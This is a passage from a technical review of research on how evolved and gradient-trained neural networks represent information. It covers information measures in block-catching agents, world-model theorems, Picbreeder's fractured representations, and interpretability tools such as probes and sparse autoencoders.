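$S_t$ is the joint state of the four sensors and $A_{t+1}$ that of the two motors, so the value can't exceed 2 bits. Subtracting it from the entropy of the motors gives the unpredicted entropy:

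$$H(A_{t+1}|S_t) = H(A_{t+1}) - I(S_t{:}A_{t+1})$$

For the two-gate reflex, the unpredicted entropy is zero, because the sensors determine every move.

In Markov Brains, predictive information rose early in evolution and then fell, while the unpredicted entropy grew. Motor entropy stayed fairly constant, so more varied movement does not explain that growth. Marstaller and colleagues conclude that internal states controlled more of the agents' behavior as the agents adapted.

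The result for networks of weighted sums is less clear. Their predictive information rose slightly, and Marstaller and colleagues also describe a weaker growth in unpredicted entropy. The two quantities add up to the entropy of the motors, so both can rise only if the movements become more varied.

Even for Markov Brains, the measure cannot exclude a delayed reflex. If a motor copies a random sensor signal two steps late, predictive information is zero although the sensor fully determines the movement. Marstaller and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that sensors can't store anything, so the delayed signal must pass through internal nodes, and that they would expect the same trend with longer delays because successive sensor readings are correlated. The first point is correct, but a plain delay line also passes its signal through internal nodes.

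An internal clock would raise the unpredicted entropy too. A hidden node that flips at every step and drives a motor makes the agent's movements less predictable from its sensors, yet holds no information about the block. One could check for this by measuring how much of the unpredicted entropy the block's features account for:

$$I(E_t{:}A_{t+1}|S_t)$$

If the features are the block's size and direction, a clock should add little or nothing to this measure. A delayed reflex could still add to it, because an old sensor reading can carry information about the block. The measure would therefore separate movements that depend on the block from those that don't, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a representation.

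### Rewarding R during evolution

If representations help an agent, evolution might work better when it rewards them directly. Schossau and colleagues tested this by multiplying each block-catcher's usual score by a bonus for R:

$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{R}{R_{\max}} + 1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent's performance and $R_{\max}$ is the largest value R could take. The bonus can at most double the score, about the same as seven extra factors of 1.1. Each condition had 128 populations that evolved for 10,000 generations, and seven other bonuses were tested the same way.

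Rewarding R as well as performance made the populations adapt faster and reach a higher average performance than rewarding performance alone. (The paper shows the size of the gain only in graphs.) The paper attributes the gain to mutations that improve the information a network holds before any other part of the network can use it. Such mutations normally bring no advantage and are easily lost by chance, but rewarding R preserves them until a later mutation connects the information to behaviour.

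Four other bonuses helped, and the largest gains came from rewarding long genomes and sparse wiring. A long genome represents nothing about falling blocks, so a bonus can speed up evolution without rewarding anything the finished agent needs. Of the two bonuses for predictive information, one rewarded sensor readings that predict the next sensor readings, and the other rewarded readings that predict the next movement. Both hindered the evolution of perfect players, which fits the view that reflexes aren't enough for this game.

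Schossau and colleagues also evolved networks to produce random-looking sequences of bits. They couldn't use R there, because the task has no environment to represent.

Kirkpatrick repeated the block-catching comparison with 800 replicate runs, and networks evolved with the bonus performed better (p = 1.88 × 10⁻⁶⁷). A p-value this small leaves little doubt that there is a difference, but it partly reflects the number of runs and doesn't measure how large the difference is.

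He then tested evolved networks on block sizes and sensor gaps they had not evolved with. Networks evolved with the bonus did better wherever the difference was significant. When he added noise to the sensors of networks after 40,000 generations, the two groups didn't differ significantly. With the bonus, evolution also reached about the same final performance in far fewer training trials, although in the worst cases the resulting networks did no better than the others on new conditions. Kirkpatrick attributes the benefit to the dynamics of evolution, not to differences in the networks' structure or components. This agrees with Schossau and colleagues' explanation, but it makes the bonus look more like an aid to evolution than evidence that good players need a high R.

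*Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation* (2015) offers a rival account, in which artificial evolution by itself doesn't generally produce representations because selection acts on behaviour, regardless of how a network produces it. On this theory, the pressure to form representations comes from having to learn, because a network whose structure matches that of its environment needs only a simple change when the environment changes in a simple way. The standard block-catching game never changes, so it would exert no such pressure. R rose in that game anyway, so the theory evidently uses a stricter notion of representation than the one R measures.

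### Agents that can reach many goals

Another approach is to work out mathematically what follows from an agent's competence alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is sufficiently capable, anyone who can query its policy can reconstruct how its environment works. The policy is the rule that maps the agent's situation and goal to an action.

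The recovered model is a table of transition probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it gives the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that the next state is $s'$. The agent must accept a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

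The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose pushing a door opens it 70% of the time. The agent may press a left button and then needs at most $k$ openings in ten pushes, or press a right button and then needs more than $k$. Up to $k = 6$, the right button gives the better chance. From $k = 7$ onwards, the left one does. An observer who sees only which button a perfect agent presses first can therefore estimate the probability as about 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields the whole table, with an error of at most

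$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent that always achieves the best possible success rate, the bound is 0.71 at depth 2, which is useless, and 0.07 at depth 101. If the agent achieves only half that rate, the bound at depth 101 rises only to 0.1.

Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the next state are exempt, because their choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered a model with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

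This is a serious problem for the claim that general competence can do without any model of the world. But the theorem is about whether an observer can extract a model from the policy. Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The model contains the rules by which the environment changes, whereas R measures information about the environment's present state, such as which block is falling.

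### Does the theorem cover an agent with one task?

The standard block-catching agent fails several of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | Block-catching agent |
|---|---|
| Finite environment with fixed rules and at least two actions | Met |
| The agent sees the complete state | Not met: four sensors with a gap |
| Every state can lead to every other | Not met: a block never changes size or direction during a fall |
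| The agent accepts many goals | Not met: it has one built-in goal |

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that can't observe everything. In the extended proof, an optimal agent can move at random after placing its bet with the first action, because it has unlimited time to complete the attempts. A block-catcher has only until the block lands, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if speed were rewarded. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without detecting that it has. If they referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looked alike could be optimal without containing a model of how that world worked.

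A result about memory comes closer to block catching. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers pairs of histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets about what will happen next. In one, the event has a probability of at least $1/2 + \gamma$; in the other, at most $1/2 - \gamma$. If $q$ is the share of cases in which the agent's memory is the same for both histories and the test separates them, its average regret (the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses) is at least

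$$\frac{q}{2}\cdot\frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$, the agent loses at least 4.4%.

The basic idea also applies to a deterministic block-catcher with one goal. If two histories leave it with the same sensor readings and the same internal state, it makes the same next move after both. If success requires different moves, it must fail in at least one case. A perfect player therefore needs different internal states whenever two histories produce the same sensor readings but require different moves.

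Nayebi emphasises that the distinctions an agent needs depend on its tasks, and that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Agents that play perfectly can therefore lack complete information about the block's features, as Bohm and colleagues found.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) examines how much a policy reveals about its environment if it is optimal for only one reward. An environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions has $m^n$ policies that assign one action to each state. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives $n\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, or 3 bits for three states and two actions.

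This result applies to single-task agents only if they see the complete state, and it implies little about representation. Being told that a policy is optimal gives $n\log_2 m$ bits even when the policy takes the same action in every state, which a machine could do with no sensors or memory. No node inside the agent has to hold that information.

An experimenter could bring the block-catching task closer to the conditions of the many-goal theorem by adding inputs that set the goal for each trial, such as catching large blocks or catching blocks that drift left. If these inputs came on only halfway through the fall, a single "move right" bit would no longer be enough. The agent would have to retain information about the block's size and direction until then, either in its nodes or in its position relative to the block.

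## Do evolved networks represent things differently from networks trained by gradient descent?

Most of the evolved networks in the earlier experiments are sparsely wired Markov Brains, whereas networks trained by gradient descent usually compute weighted sums in densely connected layers. If the two represent information differently, the cause could be their architecture or how they were optimized. Comparing them directly doesn't separate these causes, so researchers have tried changing one at a time.

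### Three kinds of network, all evolved

Hintze and colleagues changed the kind of network and used evolution throughout. On their block-catching task they evolved 400 populations each of Markov Brains, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, the recurrent networks with built-in controls for storing and clearing values. Each kind had ten hidden nodes. The researchers then compared the networks that had reached perfect play:

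| | Markov Brains | LSTMs | Plain recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached perfect play | 154 of 400 | 64 of 400 | 130 of 400 |
| Smearedness, by both formulas | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| Robustness to sensor noise | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

In the plain recurrent networks, almost every hidden node held some information about the block's direction. In the LSTMs, a few nodes favoured particular features, but other nodes also held some information about those features, and the pattern kept changing from generation to generation.

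To test robustness, the researchers gave each sensor a chance $p$ of showing a random 0 or 1 at every update, with $p$ up to 0.2. A random value is correct half the time, so at $p = 0.2$ about 10% of readings are wrong, or about 13 of the 128 in a whole fall.

Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise. They suggest that smearing might also explain catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, though they didn't test this.

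The evidence that less smeared networks tolerate more noise is weak. The graph plots individual networks, including imperfect players, but its trend line is fitted to only three points, the average for each kind of network. If smearedness and robustness were unrelated, the three kinds would still fall in exactly opposite orders one time in six. Comparing networks of the same kind would be more informative, for example by checking whether the least smeared of the 130 perfect recurrent networks also tolerate the most noise.

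Dense wiring could produce both results without one causing the other. In a fully connected network, every sensor reading reaches every hidden node at the next update. This spreads information about the block over all ten nodes, but also lets one wrong reading disturb all ten. A gate in a Markov Brain reads at most four nodes, so a wrong reading can disturb only the nodes that depend on that sensor. Hintze and colleagues attribute the smearing to the wiring. Evolving recurrent networks with sparse connections would show how much of the difference is due to dense wiring.

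The measure may also favour Markov Brains, because it misses any feature that two nodes hold only jointly. Bohm and colleagues found encrypted pairs of this kind in evolved Markov Brains, whose gates can compute XOR directly, which a single node using a weighted sum can't do. A low score could therefore mean that a Markov Brain keeps its features separate, or that it has encrypted some of them. Measuring fragmentation in the 154 perfect Markov Brains would distinguish these cases.

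The results for the LSTMs and recurrent networks have a similar problem. Hintze and colleagues don't explain how they converted these networks' continuous values to discrete states, but a later paper by two of them cites this one when it splits each node's values at their median. If they used the same method here, fluctuations too small to affect anything may have counted as information about the block, because a median split exaggerates how much a node varies.

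Hintze and colleagues point out that none of these networks was trained by gradient descent. They had no gradient method for Markov Brains and didn't see how to apply one to a task in which nobody knows the correct move at each step. So their results concern kinds of network rather than training methods, even though the paper begins and ends with the weaknesses of deep learning.

### One kind of network, trained in two ways

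*Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation* instead keeps the network the same and changes the training. The task has a known answer so that gradient training is possible. The network's input is a row of four squares containing a block that is large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or right. The block appears for two consecutive steps out of four, early, in the middle or late, which makes 24 sequences. At the end, the network must identify which of the eight blocks appeared.

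Each network had 16 recurrent nodes. The researchers evolved 50 networks over more than 2,000 generations and trained another 50 by backpropagation for 5,000 passes through the data. All 100 learned to perform the task perfectly.

They then measured transfer entropy from groups of nodes to one other node, sampling 100 groups of every size from 1 to 15 in each network. An earlier study of single pairs had found no difference between the two methods, but the group measurements did differ. Transfer per node was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and groups of two in those trained by gradient descent, and it rose more with group size in the evolved networks. "More focused" in the title refers to this higher transfer per node, not to smaller groups, since the evolved networks peaked at a larger group size.

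The evolved networks were also more robust than those trained by backpropagation, losing less performance when the researchers added random noise to the weights leading out of a group. The researchers attribute this to redundancy in the larger groups. Another possible reason is that mutations had changed the evolved networks' weights in every generation. Each weight had a 1% chance of mutating in each new copy, and a network of this size has about 450 weights, so a typical offspring differed from its parent in four or five of them. Lineages that couldn't tolerate such changes would have died out, whereas backpropagation doesn't select for that tolerance.

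The transfer entropies probably don't show information moving through the connections. If they did, adding noise to the weights leading out of a high-transfer group should do more damage than adding it elsewhere, but the study found no correlation between transfer entropy and damage for any group size or either training method. This may be because there are so few inputs. Five binary nodes have 32 possible patterns, enough to tell all 24 sequences apart. A group that identifies the sequence and the step can predict what any other node will do next, whether or not its connections to that node matter. The difference between three nodes and two may therefore reflect where the networks hold information more than how they pass it on.

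The weights of the evolved and gradient-trained networks had nearly the same distribution. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0189, which is statistically significant (p = 0.02) only because there were thousands of weights to compare. The evolved networks had somewhat more weights near zero.

The study concludes that neuroevolution optimises both function and structure, while backpropagation optimises function without regard to structure. The results don't support so strong a claim. The fitness function rewarded only small errors and correct answers, so any difference in structure was a side effect. The study also compared only one evolutionary algorithm with one gradient method, and it is unclear which gradient method was used. The paper's methods section names stochastic gradient descent, but its discussion names Adam, a variant that adapts its step sizes.

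### Pictures bred on a website

When nobody knows the correct output for each input, researchers can use an evolved network's outputs to train a second network by gradient descent. The two networks then behave the same way, even though they were produced differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with networks that draw pictures and found a much larger contrast than the one between groups of two and three nodes.

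The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, each drawn by a small network, and the visitor chose one or more as parents. The site then used a version of NEAT to mutate the parent networks, and to cross them if the visitor had picked several. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. Nobody set a target, and most networks of this kind draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

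A Picbreeder network is a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes a pixel's horizontal position $x$, vertical position $y$ and distance from the centre, plus a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel draws the picture. Its nodes apply different functions to their inputs. For example, a sine produces repeating stripes, and a bell-shaped Gaussian of $x$ produces a pattern that is symmetric from left to right.

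This makes the network unusually easy to inspect, because one can draw any hidden node in the same way as the output, by recording its value at every pixel and colouring high values blue and low ones red. The image shows everything the node does across the picture, so there is no need to list features or estimate probabilities.

These networks have no memory, so the current inputs determine the value of every node and R is zero. The networks therefore don't represent anything in the sense that R measures. Kumar and colleagues use "representation" in the machine-learning sense and ask how a network organises the computation that produces a given output.

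### The same skull inside and out

Kumar and colleagues first tried gradient training on the skull network's own wiring, with random starting weights. All three attempts got stuck before reproducing the picture. They then converted the evolved network to ordinary dense layers, a step they call layerization. Where an evolved connection skips several layers, the new network has a chain of nodes that pass the value along unchanged. The converted network computes exactly the same picture, so the dense architecture can represent the evolved solution.

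Next they gave this architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 image of the skull. The copy looks identical to the original. They did the same for the butterfly and the apple.

The networks' internal representations are very different. The evolved skull network has only 24 distinct node images, because many nodes in the converted version only pass on an earlier image. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained copy, most nodes show irregular, finely detailed patterns, and Kumar and colleagues find no symmetry until the output, after 12 layers. The evolved apple network builds the stem and body separately and then combines them, whereas its copy mixes them throughout.

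A weight sweep varies one weight at a time and redraws the picture at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem. Sweeping weights in the copies trained by gradient descent mostly produces distortions that break the symmetry and don't match any recognizable feature of the picture.

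### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

Kumar and colleagues call the organisation of the copies a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, with several mechanisms that duplicate each other's work. It is entangled if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has a single mechanism for each regularity and controls independent parts separately. They compare a fractured entangled representation to code full of copied-and-pasted passages, and a unified factored one to a program that defines each function once and reuses it.

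Two tiny networks that draw a pair of eyes make the difference concrete. (This example is simpler than anything in the paper.) Let $b(u)$ be a bump that peaks at $u = 0$ and is zero whenever $u$ is 0.4 or more away from it. The eyes should be centred at $x = 0.4$ and $x = -0.4$. One network computes

$$w\,b(|x| - 0.4)$$

and the other computes

$$w_1\,b(x - 0.4) + w_2\,b(x + 0.4)$$

If $w_1 = w_2 = w$, the two networks draw the same picture. In the first network, changing $w$ changes both eyes, and any node added later that takes only $|x|$ and $y$ as input will be symmetric whatever its weights are. The second network is fractured because its eyes match only when two separate weights happen to be equal, and changing either one alone makes the eyes differ. If $w_1$ also affected the mouth, the second network would be entangled too.

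We could not distinguish these two networks by watching their output. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the fractured entangled hypothesis in these terms: two networks can be equivalent in everything we observe and still respond differently to an intervention. Recordings of block-catchers had the same limitation, because they couldn't distinguish a node that affects behavior from a copy that doesn't.

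It's less obvious why the difference matters, since a network's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Kumar and colleagues argue that fracture harms generalisation, creativity and further learning. Their argument is clearest for further learning, because learning changes weights, as mutation does, and most small weight changes in the fractured network damage its output. The picture experiments can't test the claim about generalisation, because the copies learned from every pixel of the image, which left no unseen pixels to test them on.

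### Could the order be hidden?

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copies contain tidy features spread over several nodes, which no single node's image would show but a rotation of each layer's values would reveal. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the nodes of a layer with the combinations of them that vary most. The skull copy then looked slightly more organised but still nothing like the original.

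Principal components are only one of many possible rotations, so they also swept the weights in random directions, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull again changed in orderly ways and kept its symmetry, while the copy became distorted. Irregular patterns also appeared when they trained a network with a standard activation function, ReLU, in every hidden node, so the unusual mixture of activation functions doesn't explain them.

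The researchers judged which sweeps were meaningful by looking at pictures, and the paper gives no number for this. They chose which sweeps to print, aiming for a representative selection that showed both kinds of network at their best, and published the complete set online. Their standard is somewhat flexible. They count the skull's wink as orderly because the rest of the face stays intact, although the wink breaks the symmetry and, in the pair of small networks above, the fractured one is the one that can wink.

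Three pictures are also a small sample, and they are among the site's most notable. Kumar and colleagues cite a broader 2018 study by Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, which found that factored representations were common among Picbreeder networks.

### People, growth and the absence of a goal

We shouldn't credit all this to evolution, because the Picbreeder networks differ from their copies in at least three other ways, which Kumar and colleagues discuss at length.

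One difference is that people did the selecting. People tend to find symmetry attractive, so they probably kept symmetric pictures and discarded lopsided ones long before anything looked like a skull. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, followed by something like a face and later the skull. Each new part could build on nodes that were already symmetric.

Another difference is that NEAT begins with very small networks and occasionally adds a node or connection, whereas the copies were full size from the start and training changed all their weights at once.

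The third difference, which Kumar and colleagues suspect matters most, is that nobody was trying to produce a skull when the original evolved. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting. The copies were trained to match a fixed target, and training rewarded any change that brought the pixels closer to it. It gave no separate reward for encoding the resemblance between the left and right halves.

Kumar and colleagues write that fractured representations are likely to arise in evolutionary algorithms as well, especially when these pursue a single fixed objective. They support this warning with an experiment that Woolley and Stanley published in 2011, in which NEAT evolved networks to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, without people guiding the search. The resulting networks had many more nodes and connections than the originals. Their size is only indirect evidence of fracture,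 since a large network could still be well organised.

This warning applies to nearly every evolved network discussed so far, because block-catchers evolve towards a fixed goal. The perfect player whose formulas Marstaller and colleagues published has lopsided wiring, even though the game is symmetric. The delays that Bohm and colleagues found are also untidy, since they encrypt a bit and then decrypt it. Evolution towards a score can evidently produce convoluted networks, so the order in the Picbreeder networks must come partly from the way people used the site.

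Two studies from 2026 begin to separate these influences. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* reruns Picbreeder but replaces the people who chose the images with AI models that can interpret them. The models receive little guidance and follow their own preferences. The study aimed to recreate the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its representations, so it doesn't yet show whether networks bred this way have unified representations. It does provide material for testing this, but finding unified representations wouldn't completely rule out the influence of human taste, which the models may have absorbed from their training data.

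*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) evolves picture-drawing networks towards a fixed reward, without a person choosing among the pictures. The networks reach about the same size under either of its two rewards, but those rewarded for compositionality, roughly how much of the picture is made of reusable parts, recombine their features more. This suggests that a fixed goal doesn't have to produce poorly organised networks, and that what the goal rewards also matters. The result doesn't contradict Woolley and Stanley, because rewarding structure in general is different from requiring one particular skull.

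### Wiring that helps gradient descent

If growth matters because of the wiring it produces, gradient descent should do better when it starts with that wiring. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode the wiring of a converted Picbreeder network and retrained the others from random values. Many of the resulting nodes were symmetric, but the network was only partly organised, and the result depended on the training settings. Gradient descent never recovered the evolved solution, even though that solution was available.

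Another method looks for suitable wiring without any help from Picbreeder. It trains a dense network, finds pairs of nodes in the same layer with nearly identical images, deletes one node from each pair and trains again. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining nodes showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. Other ways of pruning to the same number of weights didn't have this effect, so it matters which connections remain. Each picture also had a best number of layers, and the results quickly got worse with more or fewer.

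Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they score the quality of a network numerically. They change each non-zero weight slightly and use an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still shows, say, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it does. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0 on the skull, butterfly and apple, while those pruned by the new method scored above zero on all three. But a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes this test, so a high score may indicate that a network is hard to damage rather than well organised. Recording how much the picture changed would distinguish a weight that adjusts the mouth from one that does nothing.

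Do and colleagues also describe the evidence they build on as limited, because the Picbreeder pictures came from a process that people curated. When they applied their own method to other pictures, they again found symmetric nodes and a best depth, though the effect was weaker for natural scenes with varied backgrounds.

### A learned pressure towards regularity

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the dense wiring alone and changed what gradient descent is asked to minimise. (Two of them, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the 2025 study.) They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, or UFO. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and tries to reconstruct it on the other side. The main network then minimises

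$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is its error on the picture, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the main network's node values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second error counts.

In one version, the autoencoder compresses each node's image from 65,536 values to two. It can do this reasonably well only if the images are simple or resemble one another, so training pushes the main network to make them so. The main network can't reduce this pressure by shrinking its values, because the program rescales each node's image before compressing it. The pressure is zero for the first 1,000 steps, so that the network can start learning the picture, and reaches full strength at step 5,000.

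The autoencoder also learns during training. If it learned from every pixel, it might become good at reconstructing irregular images, and the pressure would fade. The method therefore updates it only on the pixels where its error is already lowest, a quarter of them in this version. Another version compresses a whole layer's values at one pixel into four numbers.

Both versions produced butterfly networks with more symmetric and regular nodes than ordinary gradient training did. But the quality varied with the random starting weights, and poorly chosen settings kept the network from drawing the picture properly. Even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

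A network can also have regular node images without having a unified representation. In the small example with two eyes, the fractured network's output is perfectly symmetric as long as its two weights are equal. A hidden node could be symmetric for the same fragile reason. Weight sweeps would reveal this, but Sheppard and colleagues show only the node images for their butterflies. They also report that the version that compresses single nodes has many redundant nodes, and redundancy is part of what "fractured" means. Their results show that gradient descent can produce regular nodes, but not yet that it can produce networks organised like the evolved ones.

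For a quantitative test, they turned to arithmetic. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Such a network first memorises its training problems and only much later begins to solve the others, a delayed jump known as grokking. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps pulling weights towards zero, it took a median of 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on problems it hadn't seen. The table gives the median when the researchers added an autoencoder, with eight runs for each version:

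| What the autoencoder compresses | Updated selectively | Updated on everything | Never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node across problems | 48,000 | 79,000 | 92,000 |
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's nodes for one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 |

(Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier symbol.) Selective updating gave the fastest median in every row, which supports the idea behind it. But for whole layers, an autoencoder with fixed random weights provided much of the gain, so some of the benefit comes from compressing the layers into fewer dimensions rather than from anything the autoencoder learned about regularity.

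Without weight decay, the best version cut the median from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, a factor of 114, although two of its eight runs never succeeded. The factors depend on the baseline, and the researchers chose the amount of weight decay partly because it made the ordinary network succeed reliably after about 100,000 steps. Each step also takes more computation when there is a second network to train. Still, a difference of this size is better evidence that regularity helps learning than how the node images look.

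Sheppard and colleagues cite two works that extend the comparison. In a May 2026 thesis, Kevin Xu applies total variation, a measure of how much an image fluctuates from pixel to pixel, to the nodes of picture-drawing networks. This measure could replace some of the judging by eye, though smoothness alone wouldn't show whether two halves of a face share a mechanism. In a forthcoming report, Lehman and Stanley argue that unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting, which Hintze and colleagues tentatively linked to smearing in 2018.

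## Can larger trained networks be read in the same way?

The methods for reading evolved networks work largely because the networks are small. Researchers could record every state a network entered during play, search every subset of its eight memory nodes, or print its complete logic on half a page. By contrast, a language model can have thousands of nodes in a single layer.

A network of 1,000 nodes has about $10^{301}$ sets of nodes. The search for relay information avoids testing them all by removing one node at a time, but it relies on estimated entropies at every step. Hintze and Adami warn that estimates from limited samples are noisy and biased, which can make the search remove the wrong node.

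Even if investigators reduce each node's continuous value to one bit, the joint states are just as numerous, so R would come out near its maximum with any feasible number of recordings. It is also impossible to list everything a language model's text might be about, whereas anyone who knows the block game can list size, side and direction.

Researchers who study large networks therefore rarely count states. They usually train a second, simpler model to interpret the network, or build the network differently so that there is less to interpret.

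### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a network's activations, the values of its nodes. The simplest kind computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i m_i + b\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is the activation of node $i$ and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that, say, the block is large. The investigator labels many examples, finds the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ by gradient training, and tests the probe on new examples. This works with thousands of nodes because the probe needs only one weight per node.

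The probe's error on new examples gives a minimum for the mutual information. If $L$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer, then, apart from sampling error,

$$I(E{:}M) \geq H(E) - L$$

If the block's size has an entropy of 1 bit and the probe's loss is 0.2 bits, the activations hold at least 0.8 bits of information about size. They may hold more, because a probe that only adds up weighted activations can't decode a feature that two nodes encode as an XOR. A probe with hidden layers could, but the more powerful the probe, the more likely it is to compute the feature from raw inputs that the network merely passes along.

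Unlike R, a probe doesn't subtract what the current input already shows. The camera's node, which copies its sensor, has an R of 0 but would give a probe the full bit. One remedy is to train one probe on the sensors alone and another on the sensors and activations together:

$$R \approx L_S - L_{S,M}$$

This estimate can be too high or too low, since either probe may be imperfect. In a transformer, R also depends on what we count as the current input, $S$. The activations are a fixed function of all the text so far, so R is zero if $S$ includes the whole text. If $S$ is only the latest word, R includes anything the network has carried over from earlier words.

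Probes can also give convincing results for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It cites cases where probes, and even causal tests, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It argues that a finding should have to beat explicit alternatives. One such alternative is a network of the same size with random weights, as it was for R.

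### Reading a board and then changing it

The best-known test of a probe by intervention used the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on 64 squares. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They never gave it the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could recover from its activations which squares were empty, black or white.

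The researchers then altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with one disc flipped, and let the network continue. Its predictions mostly changed to the moves legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence than a knockout, which shows only that something breaks, because damage alone would be unlikely to produce the particular new moves that the altered board implies.

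These probes needed a hidden layer because plain weighted sums predicted the discs' colours poorly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that weighted sums work well for predicting whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's colour is the XOR of that feature and whose turn it is, so the network's representation of the board had seemed complicated only because the investigators had probed for colour.

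### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find features that nobody has listed. Researchers usually use one because of a hypothesis called superposition, which Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Under this hypothesis, a network with too few neurons (the nodes in its hidden layers) uses the same neurons to represent unrelated things because those things rarely interfere with each other. For example, a well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

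For example, two nodes could represent three features if feature A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions 120 degrees apart. We can read a feature by multiplying each node's value by the matching number in that feature's pair and adding the products.

| Features present | Node values | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
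| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two nodes can hold three features if we ignore negative readings and the features rarely occur together. When all three are present, they cancel out and the nodes carry no signal. By the measures used for evolved networks, both the features and the nodes would count as smeared, even though each feature has its own direction.

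A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions. It expands the activations $m$ into a longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild them from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e m + b_e), \qquad \hat{m} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries of $f$ at once. The method assumes that features are directions, that few occur together, and that a reconstruction with few entries will pick out the features the network uses. It replaces the list of features with a dictionary of unnamed ones, so a person or another AI model still has to look at the texts that activate each entry and work out what those texts have in common.

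The reconstruction also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that putting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which can lose still more.

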